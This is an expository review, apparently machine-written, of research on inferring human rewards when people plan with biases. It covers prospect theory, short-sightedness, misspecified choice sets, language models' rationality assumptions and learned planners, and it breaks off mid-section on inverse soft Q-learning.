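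Evans and colleagues' system doesn't need to be given k. It starts with uniform priors over the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience, random error and type of planner, and computes the probability of every combination given the path the person took. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the system considers only a small family of planners. Even within this family, several explanations often fit the same path. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have chosen that route to avoid donuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

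To test these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had seen the walker choose the café twice before, and they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second experiment, participants saw no such history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs (for instance, that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop) and plain preferences more than temptation. For each walk, the model's three leading explanations were the same as the participants'.

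In the third experiment, the walker chose donuts twice and the café once. A model that includes temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. A model without temptation infers that the walker preferred donuts and treats the café visit as random error.

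Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because it shows only that the system's assumptions match those people make about each other. The walkers were drawings on a grid, so they had no real preferences to check the system's answers against. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human opinion.

### Planning around a cautious partner

A bias model can be useful to a teammate that only has to predict what the person will do next. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a robot arm that stacks cups with a person. The pair can build a stable tower, which always earns 20 points, or an unstable one, which earns 105 points but collapses 80% of the time. The unstable tower averages 21 points, slightly more than the stable one, so a Boltzmann-rational model cannot give the stable tower a probability above 50% at any value of β.

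Kwon and colleagues replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities:

- Rewards: v(x) = xᵃ for a gain of x, and −λ · |x|ᵇ for a loss. Exponents below 1 make each extra point count for less, and a λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains.
- Probabilities: w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c), where c can differ between gains and losses. A c below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones.

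The Boltzmann formula then uses the distorted values. With a = 0.8 and undistorted probabilities, the sure 20 points have a distorted value of 11.0. The 105 points have a distorted value of 41.4, and a 20% chance of them has a value of 8.3, so the model predicts the stable tower. Inflating the 20% chance raises the value of the gamble, so the flattening of large rewards must outweigh this effect for the prediction to hold.

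In an online study with 50 participants, most chose the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model matched the choices far better than the Boltzmann model did. The comparison slightly favors prospect theory, because Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they scored them on, and prospect theory has five more adjustable parameters. But the Boltzmann model could not have produced a majority for the stable tower, however much data it was fitted to.

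The laboratory study is more informative about teamwork. Ten people each practised ten times with the arm and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the Boltzmann model kept reaching for cups that suited the unstable tower, got in the person's way, and had to plan again. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants rated this version as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was not quite statistically significant.

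An earlier part of the paper shows the same pattern among 30 people deciding whether to drive through a yellow light. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better bet. In the fitted model, drivers stop because they overestimate both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. Some of them may instead dislike running red lights, a preference that the experiment's fines left out.

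It is also unclear whether caution in the cup-stacking task is a bias. Kwon and colleagues describe it as one, but taking the guaranteed 20 points is not a mistake for someone who values each extra point less than the last. The curve v could be part of the partner's reward rather than the planner. This distinction didn't matter for the robot in the task, which helped with whichever tower the person had chosen, but it would have mattered for a robot that tried to persuade people to build the unstable tower.

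### When a known bias helps

An agent might be expected to learn most from a person who makes no mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can be easier to learn from, provided that the agent knows the bias. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values a state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

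The value of a state is what the best action brings in now, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives different biases:

- Replacing the maximum with a softer choice gives Boltzmann-style random error.
- Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, or an exaggerated sense of control.
- Distorting the reward R gives aversion to losses.
- Replacing the sum with a maximum gives a person who cares only about the best moment.
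- Lowering γ, or cutting off the calculation after a few steps, gives short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, because checking the inference requires knowing the true reward, and working out a real person's true reward already requires assumptions about their biases. The simulations used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. Every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the simulated person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than flawless behaviour did.

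One reason is that a perfect planner's choices show only which option is best. If every candidate reward puts tomatoes first, a perfect planner always fetches tomatoes and the agent learns nothing. A Boltzmann-rational partner might fetch them 95% of the time under one reward and 60% under another, so the agent can infer how strong the preference is from how often the partner fetches them.

Short-sightedness can help an agent infer a person's goal in a different way. Chan and colleagues used a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes to avoid and two cells that give rewards. They compared two cases in which the far cell is worth 4 and the near cell is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the far cell in both cases. A person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the near cell when it is worth 1 and for the far cell when it is worth 0. An agent that knows about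 the five-step limit can therefore tell the two cases apart by watching this person, but not by watching the perfect planner.

A simulated driving task gave the same result. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, but those who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate rewards. The agent learned almost nothing from the second group.

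### Mistaking short-sightedness for a preference

The same grid shows what happens when the agent assumes the wrong planner. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom of the grid and walks to it. An agent that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational takes them to have compared both rewards, so it infers that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one.

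A simplified calculation, without the ice, the holes or discounting, shows the size of the error. It assumes that each of the two rewards can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all 25 combinations equally likely at first. The true rewards are 1 at the bottom and 4 at the top, and the person walks to the bottom.

| What the agent assumes | What it infers | Probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the walk) | All 25 combinations are possible | 4% |
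| The person sees only the bottom reward | The bottom reward is above 0 | 5% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10 | The bottom reward is at least as large as the top one, almost certainly | Less than 1 in 100 trillion |

An agent using the correct model learns very little from this walk, since the person would have gone to the bottom whatever the top reward was. An agent using the Boltzmann model becomes almost certain of something false. If it then led the person to the bottom reward every time, the person would lose 3 points on each trip, and the agent would have done better not to watch them.

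Chan and colleagues found this pattern across their random environments and the driving task. When the agent modelled each bias correctly, the differences between biases were fairly small. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead did much more harm than the bias itself, and could leave the agent worse off than if it had kept its prior.

An approximate model of the person's bias was often good enough. An agent that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor but the person stopped planning after a fixed number of steps.

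This is encouraging only if the agent assumes the right type of bias. Suppose the kitchen agent assumes an overestimate of 8. If explanation A is true and the real overestimate is 10, the agent is wrong only about the bias's strength. It infers a small taste worth 2, still concludes that onion soup is better for the partner, and rightly corrects them. If explanation B is true, the agent is wrong about the type of bias. It makes the same inference and corrects a partner who wasn't making a mistake.

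### How wrong a model can be

No designer will have a perfect model of people, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one reassuring one. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The reward depends on unknown parameters θ, and the agent picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely.

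When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever, even a very small error in the agent's model of a person can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward. For any set of observed actions, any model the agent might assume, and any error size ε above zero, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan construct a person whose behaviour stays within ε of the model in every state and under every reward, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared distance between the person's true reward parameters θ and the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

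One example of the construction is a choice of any number between 0 and 1. When θ is near 1, high numbers have the best reward, and when θ is near 0, low numbers do. The agent sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. But when this person's true θ is near 0, they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1, which includes the one action the agent saw. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias barely changes their overall behaviour, so the model's error is almost zero.

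Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider this unlikely in practice, which seems fair. The bias has to match the observed actions exactly, and the same person would hardly ever choose a number slightly outside the interval.

The reassuring result rules out such cases with two conditions:

- With a correct model of the person, the observed behaviour would point to a single best-fitting reward.
- Both the real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c.

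Roughly, the condition on curvature requires that an action which has lost appeal as θ rises does not regain it as θ rises further. If raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it again should not send them back to vanilla. Under both conditions,

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence between the real and assumed policies

where the divergence is measured at the true reward, in the states the person actually visits. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the ceiling on the reward error in proportion.

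The curvature condition can fail in quite ordinary settings. The paper gives a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The bound can also be very loose. For short-sighted people, the paper limits the divergence to

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) · (1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. The paper's own gridworld has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person whose real factor is 0.9, the formula gives 1,200. The squared error in θ could never exceed 9 there, so the guarantee is worth little unless c is very large.

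The experiments are therefore at least as important as the theorem. In simulated gridworlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the reward error stayed small whenever the divergence was small. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The agent had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved as its model of the player shifted step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the policy that imitated the real players.

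This test is favourable because each new model was a blend of the old one and the right answer. A designer who replaces one theory of human error with another may not get any closer to the right answer. The experimenters also knew where the pad was and could assume that the players wanted to land on it.

The kitchen example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose explanation A is true, but the agent wrongly assumes that the partner forecasts correctly. The agent infers a taste worth 10 and then predicts the tomato trips perfectly, so the partner's behaviour doesn't reveal the error. The error appears only at the true reward, where the taste is zero and the model predicts tomatoes 12% of the time, but the partner chooses them 95% of the time. The theorem depends on this gap, which the agent cannot measure without already knowing what the partner wants.

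### Options the person never saw

An agent can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more, and getting fewer peanuts.

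In the Boltzmann formula, the mistake is in the denominator, which sums over the options the person is assumed to have considered. The kitchen partner could be in the same position if they care only about points but have never noticed the onion dispenser. Their options are then the tomato plan, worth 6, and making nothing, worth 0. With β = 0.5 they choose tomatoes 95% of the time, the same as under explanations A and B. An agent that assumes they rejected onion soup will infer that they have a taste for tomatoes worth 10. Pointing at the dispenser would be enough to help this partner, who has neither a planning fallacy nor an unusual taste.

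Freedman and colleagues simulated many pairs of option sets, one for the person and one that the robot attributed to them, and measured how much the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Usually it lost nothing, because the mistaken belief led to the same behaviour. The average loss depended on how the two sets overlapped:

| Was the best option open to the person? | How the sets differed | Average loss | Largest loss |
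|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each contained options the other lacked | About 0 | 1.2 |
| No | The robot's set contained all the person's options and more | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| No | Each contained options the other lacked | 2.1 | 24.7 |

The large losses arise when the person picks the best of a few bad options, but the robot assumes that all their other options were better. The choice then looks like the worst one, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulation, the person wanted a short path with little lava, and the robot concluded that they wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

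Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a broad set of options, because a set that includes everything the person considered also includes the options they rightly rejected. This helps only if the person considered at least two options. The peanut shopper considered only one, and the robot's larger set caused the error.

Some of these mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same option from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the one they considered or the one the robot assumes they considered, the expected loss is zero. But real oversights are not symmetrical like this. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that is what the word "goal" suggests, while the robot assumed they had also considered avoiding the lava by never reaching the goal. This one false assumption made the robot's inference very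 poor.

### What language models expect of people

A language model used as an assistant has no explicit theory of human bias, but researchers can infer its assumptions about people from its predictions. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether the models were simulating or predicting people, their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people always choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices. An assistant with that expectation would reach for the unstable tower's cups, as Kwon and colleagues' Boltzmann robot did.

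People make a similar mistake about each other, tending to treat other people's choices as rational. When Liu and colleagues had the models infer things about a person from that person's choices, the inferences correlated strongly with those of human participants. The models matched how people expect others to behave, which differs from how others actually behave. This also weakens the test that Evans and colleagues used, because a model can agree with human judges by sharing their errors.

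Later tests had mixed results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of the participants in published experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced the direction of some human biases, such as overreacting to random changes in demand when the market was stable, but on average their decisions were closer to optimal than people's. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, predicted how individual people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing would choose between lotteries. Both predicted more caution than the people showed, though o1-mini came closer. Assuming that everyone maximises the average payoff would not produce this error, so the models' mistakes don't always come from treating people as too rational.

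Most research on newer models measures what they choose for themselves. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), frontier reasoning models choose between gambles almost like risk-neutral maximisers, while conversational models are less predictable. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in preference tasks and often gave rational answers in belief tasks. Neither result shows how these models predict a human partner's behaviour, because a model that chooses rationally could still predict other people's mistakes accurately.

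*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) comes closest to the kitchen problem, although it tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model learned that people had chosen 28 units of a currency called Tenits over 26 units of one called Tanas. The obvious explanation is that 28 is more than 26, but in every query GPT-4o's written answer treated the choice as a preference for Tenits. The language models in the study then favoured options paid in the currency that people had picked, and the effect was nearly as large as when people actually preferred one currency. An assistant that made the same mistake could conclude that a kitchen partner likes onions when the partner is making onion soup for the points.

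## Learning the partner's planning process from data

If a designer doesn't know which bias a partner has, the agent could learn how the partner plans as well as what they want. Shah and colleagues tested this idea. They argue that people are too complex for anyone to know exactly which bias a person is showing, so any bias the designer names is bound to be somewhat wrong. A neural network trained on enough behaviour might learn biases that nobody has described.

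An agent can't infer both a partner's reward and their planning process from behavior without any assumptions, because every reward fits every policy when combined with a suitable planner. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for assumptions weaker than assuming a particular bias, and measured how well an agent could infer rewards using them.

### A planner that can learn

Shah and colleagues represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure is modeled on a standard planning method. The planner receives a description of the environment and a reward, so the same planner can work in many environments.

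Value iteration starts by giving every state a value of zero, then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, the formula for how a perfect planner values a state. Suppose the last cell of a corridor gives a reward of 10 points once, and γ is 0.9. The first round of updates gives that cell a value of 10, the second gives its neighbour a value of 9, and the third gives the next cell 8.1. Each round extends the reward's effect one cell further. Shah and colleagues' network runs ten rounds, so it plans roughly ten steps ahead.

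On a grid, a move leads only to neighbouring cells, so the same small calculation can update every cell's value. The value iteration network does this with convolutions, which image-recognition networks use to apply one set of weights across a whole picture. Its weights serve as the probabilities P in the Bellman equation, and the network learns them from data. For example, if the weights understated the chance of slipping sideways, the network would plan like an overconfident person.

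The network's output changes smoothly with its weights and with the reward it receives. Gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error, can therefore improve either one. The error is the mismatch between the observed policy π and the network's policy f:

error = −Σ π(a | s) · log f(a | s)

where the sum runs over states and actions. Three training steps use this error:

- Train-Planner keeps the rewards fixed and adjusts the network's weights.
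- Train-Reward keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards.
- Train-Jointly adjusts both.

### Assumptions in place of a named bias

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so what the agent learns about the planner in one environment helps in the others. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits for different tasks. Even under this assumption, the reversed reward would still fit, because a planner that always seeks the lowest reward can be just as consistent across environments. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of ruling out the reversed reward.

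Algorithm 1 assumes that the agent knows what the person wants in some of the environments. It runs Train-Planner on those, then freezes the planner and runs Train-Reward on the rest.

In the running example, the agent could use a practice kitchen with onions in both dispensers. If the far onions cook faster, the near and far plans can still score 10 and 6, respectively, but a taste for tomatoes can't affect the choice. A partner who goes to the far dispenser 95% of the time must be overestimating the far plan by 10 points. The agent assumes the partner makes the same error in the tomato kitchen and infers no taste for tomatoes. A partner who goes to the far dispenser only 12% of the time forecasts the scores correctly, so the agent attributes their tomato trips in the other kitchen to a taste worth 10 points. These inferences require the agent to know that the partner wants only points in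 the practice kitchen and doesn't, for instance, enjoy the walk.

Algorithm 2 knows none of the rewards, and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It has three stages:

1. Simulate perfect planners in random environments and train the network to imitate them.
2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards jointly to fit the person's behaviour.

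The starting point matters because gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to settle on a nearby solution. Training that starts from a perfect planner is unlikely to end at one that seeks low rewards, because the two are far apart.

This assumption favours explanation B in the running example. The agent first estimates a taste worth 10, which leaves no error for joint training to reduce, so the agent never attributes the partner's deviation to the planning fallacy.

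### Tests on simulated people

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 people, whom they call demonstrators. Six make no random errors. They are a perfect planner, the naive and sophisticated planners that Evans and colleagues described, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The overconfident planner overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result. The other six plan in the same ways but choose actions with the Boltzmann formula, which adds random errors.

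The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven cells that carried positive or negative rewards. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and the results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. Algorithm 1 was given the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and inferred them for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 was given none of the rewards, but it also trained on 7,000 simulated policies from a perfect planner.

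Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by having an optimal planner maximise it and measuring how much true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational planner, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator. The table's last column gives the paper's averages, and the two columns before it give averages of the paper's results for individual demonstrators.

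| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start, joint training) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
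| Exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms did better than assuming either kind of planner. Much of the gain came from handling noise better. For a demonstrator who was only noisy, assuming a perfect planner recovered 8.5% of the reward, while both algorithms recovered about 91%. A perfect planner makes no random moves, so an agent that assumes perfect planning presumably has to infer false rewards to explain the random moves it sees.

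Learning also helped with some systematic biases. For the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners, Algorithm 1 recovered almost 99% of the reward, while neither fixed assumption recovered more than about 77%. But when the demonstrators had no noise, assuming a perfect planner worked as well as learning, even though five of the six were biased.

Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that assumes perfect planning can still identify the best cell, as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. Going there and staying put is enough for a high score, so the agent can do well despite many wrong inferences about the other cells. Assuming perfect planning would do more harm in the kitchen, because under explanation A the partner ends up with the worse soup, and the agent would mistake that soup for the best option.

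Algorithm 1, which is given some of the rewards, has the higher average, but Algorithm 2 did better for six of the 12 demonstrators. Shah and colleagues attribute this to Algorithm 2 starting from the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, which was true of most of their demonstrators. Without the joint training that follows, Algorithm 2 would be the same as assuming a perfect planner, which scored 67.0%, so the joint training accounts for the rise to 86.4%.

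### What approximate planning costs

A value iteration network only approximates good planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance far more than learning the bias helps. To measure the harm, they replaced the network with an exact planner, using a smooth approximation to the maximum in the Bellman equation so that gradient descent would still work. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%.

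The paper's text reports 86.2% for Algorithm 2 in this comparison, but its appendix lists that number for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn. The version that trains them together, which is how the paper defines Algorithm 2, recovered 88.5%. The exact planner is about 10 points ahead of both.

But a perfect demonstrator has no bias to learn, so learning could only make the result worse in this comparison. The results for the other demonstrators are more mixed. The exact planner did better than Algorithm 1 for all six demonstrators without noise and worse for five of the six with noise. It recovered only 8.7% for the demonstrator whose only flaw was noise, and its overall average is almost 18 points below Algorithm 1's.

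The conclusion therefore holds for people who are biased but consistent, but fails for most of those who also make random errors, as real people do. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might still beat the network, but Shah and colleagues report no such test for the noisy demonstrators. The designer of that planner would have to know how noisy the person is, and learning was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

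### Accurate predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The results for the perfect demonstrator are:

| Method | Reward recovered | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
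| Training in turn, near-optimal start | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| Training in turn, no such start | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted this demonstrator's actions best inferred a nearly useless reward, while the one that inferred the best reward did little better than guessing among the five possible actions. The pattern also held for the other demonstrators. For all 12, joint training without the near-optimal start made the most accurate predictions and the exact planner the least accurate.

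A network and a reward trained together can predict the demonstrator's moves accurately even when the reward is wrong, because training only tests them as a pair. The network might learn to head for cells with low reward values, or to use the values in some stranger way, and the predictions would still be accurate. But an agent meant to help the person keeps only the reward and replaces the person's planner with a good planner of its own. If the reward values give the right behavior only when combined with the original network, the agent will pursue the wrong goal.

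The exact planner's low accuracy may be partly an artefact. Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good, so a prediction can be counted as wrong even when the reward is correct. A network can learn which of these actions a simulated demonstrator tends to pick, but the exact planner cannot.

The 2.6% is also hard to explain because the paper reports the same figure, with the same margin of error, for all 12 demonstrators, even though the rewards were inferred from different behaviour. The gap between prediction and reward doesn't depend on this figure, though. When the planner and the rewards were trained in turn, the near-optimal start made almost no difference to prediction, but it raised the reward collected from below zero to most of what was available.

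Researchers often judge a model of a person by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't trained on. A designer who used that test here would have chosen the nearly useless reward, even though the test used new environments.

### Learning how far people look ahead

All of these demonstrators were simulated. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards and a planning limit from real people playing two games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and overtook other cars.

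Their method builds on adversarial IRL, in which two parts train against each other. One part generates moves, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the person's moves. The discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the person as

D(s, a) = exp(R(s, a)) / (exp(R(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the generator's policy. The R in this formula becomes the reward that the generator tries to earn, which pushes its moves towards the person's.

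Kim and colleagues use several generators, each with a different planning depth (2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing game). Each generator adds up rewards over that many steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Once the generators are trained, another network learns which mixture of depths best fits the person in each situation, so the model can represent a player who looks further ahead on an empty road than in front of a car.

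The method makes up for the missing information with several assumptions. All the depths share one reward, so a change in someone's behavior between situations can count as a change in foresight. The designers fix the list of depths in advance. They also add the game's end-of-round payoffs, such as a bonus for crossing early and a penalty for a collision, to the generators' objective. The method therefore assumes from the start that the players want to cross unharmed.

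The system predicted 64.7% of the crossing players' actions on rounds it had not trained on, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Some of this gain comes from letting the depth vary within a round, since a version that kept the mixture fixed for each round scored 61.7% for the crossing players and 67.5% for the drivers. But a network that copied the players without inferring any reward did better than all of them, with 68.9% and 79.4%. Kim and colleagues infer a reward and a depth because these describe the player, so prediction can't be the only test of whether the description is right.

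The formula for D shows how the description could go wrong. If the generator matched the person perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than chance, so D would be ½ everywhere and R(s, a) would equal log π(a | s). The reward would then only reflect how often the person takes each action, much like the greedy pair. Kim and colleagues checked for this by dividing the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to the part of the road and how close the cars were. The learned reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, even though the players waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them, so the reward doesn't just copy behaviour. This doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, because a perfect planner would also let a car pass.

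The inferred depth should also be interpreted cautiously. Kim and colleagues show that if each generator's estimate of later rewards were exact, training would on average push all the generators towards the same choices, whatever their depth. The differences between depths therefore come from errors in those estimates. Kim and colleagues describe the depth as a proxy for foresight, and they don't treat the learned reward as the player's true reward.

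They did compare the depth with evidence other than the behaviour used to estimate it. Players who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire varied their depth less between situations, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after controlling for how well people had played. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their depth more when a car was close ahead, but this measure varied considerably between training runs. Such a questionnaire could be useful to an agent because it provides evidence about the planner that doesn't come from the actions used to infer the reward.

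Limiting how far ahead the planner looks has also proved useful at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, which inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. According to Kim and colleagues, planning only ten steps ahead predicted those routes at least as well as planning without a limit. This is a good reason to suggest routes with the limited planner, which needs less computation, but it is weaker evidence about how far ahead drivers think. A model can predict routes accurately without planning the way drivers do, just as accurate predictions did not identify the right reward in the grids.

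### Assuming that people improve

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes instead that people eventually stop making mistakes. In one version, the person's average regret per step shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. The best action is then easy to infer, because the paper proves that the agent can just guess whatever the person did last. Over time, the regret from these guesses stays close to the person's own.

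The same paper proves that, in this version, no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options, because someone who has settled on the best option reveals as little about the others as a perfect planner does.

On this assumption, a partner who never stops fetching tomatoes must want tomatoes. That conclusion would be wrong if the partner had a planning fallacy that experience doesn't cure. Longer observation might not expose the error, because Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish a person with one kind of fixed bias from an unbiased person in a different environment.

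### Fixing the reward to find the bias

Some researchers avoid the tie by assuming they know the reward and inferring only the person's limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning depth and working memory. Its simulated players pay to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. How much the agent can learn depends on the tree, and no single tree was best for every purpose. What the agent can learn in Algorithm 1's practice kitchens would likewise depend on the kitchen. If the nearest ingredient is also the best one, a partner who plans one step ahead makes the same trips as one who plans three steps ahead.

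Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferred what a driver fails to notice. In their model, the driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only a set C of the objects on it. The probability of each picture is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, |C| is the number of objects to keep in mind, and H(C) represents habits, such as ignoring ice. The designers choose the list of possible habits in advance, and the agent estimates how strong each one is.

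In a small grid world, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated their habits regarding ice and cones fairly accurately. Habits regarding parked cars were harder to estimate. The penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that the simulated drivers usually noticed it whatever their habit, so their behaviour revealed less about the habit.

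Banerjee and colleagues also tried, without success, to explain a simulated driver's bias by a different reward. The driver tended to overlook ice, and drove over two icy patches about equally often. They gave an IRL system the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, along with adjustable noise and discounting. The best fit was a much more erratic driver who mostly crossed only the first patch and sometimes missed the goal.

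This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bonus could take only a very simple form. A reward that could vary freely with every cell and action would have fitted the driver perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues then recovered simulated drivers' habits in scenes from real traffic recordings, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. They leave testing on human drivers, and inferring the reward and the habits together, for later work.

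## Learning what the partner believes about the effects of actions

A person's internal dynamics model is their set of beliefs about what their actions will cause. If these beliefs are wrong, an action that looks like a mistake may be close to the best choice given those beliefs. Explanation A in the running example is such a case, because fetching tomatoes would be the right plan if the trips were as quick as the partner thinks.

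Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer from people's behaviour what they believe their actions will do. Their everyday examples include hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. They also cite an older experiment in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how a projectile would move.

Like Banerjee and colleagues' work on what drivers overlook, the method avoids confusing a bias with a different reward by fixing the reward. The agent first learns the person's beliefs by watching them on training tasks where the designer already knows what they want. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what the person does on new tasks.

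### Inverse soft Q-learning

The method has to use only a person's actions to infer which outcomes they expected. A designer can usually learn how a game works by recording what followed each action, but can't learn a person's beliefs this way, because the outcome the person expected may never have happened.

It assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. The values in the formula come from the soft Bellman equation:

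Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The equation is "soft" because V replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version. For example, two actions worth 2 each give a V of about 2.7 instead of 2. Standard IRL uses the real dynamics for T and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues instead search for T, using a known reward for R.

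Suppose a game ends after one press of "left" or "right", and reaching the cell on the left is worth 2. Someone who understands the controls presses left 88% of the time, but one player presses right 88% of the time. For this player, the right button must therefore have a Q-value 2 points higher than the left button. Since the reward is known, this is possible only if the player is sure that the right button leads to the left cell and that the left button doesn't.

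In longer tasks, the agent could try out one set of beliefs after another and solve the soft Bellman equation each time, but this quickly becomes too slow. Inverse soft Q-learning adjusts the values and the beliefs together:

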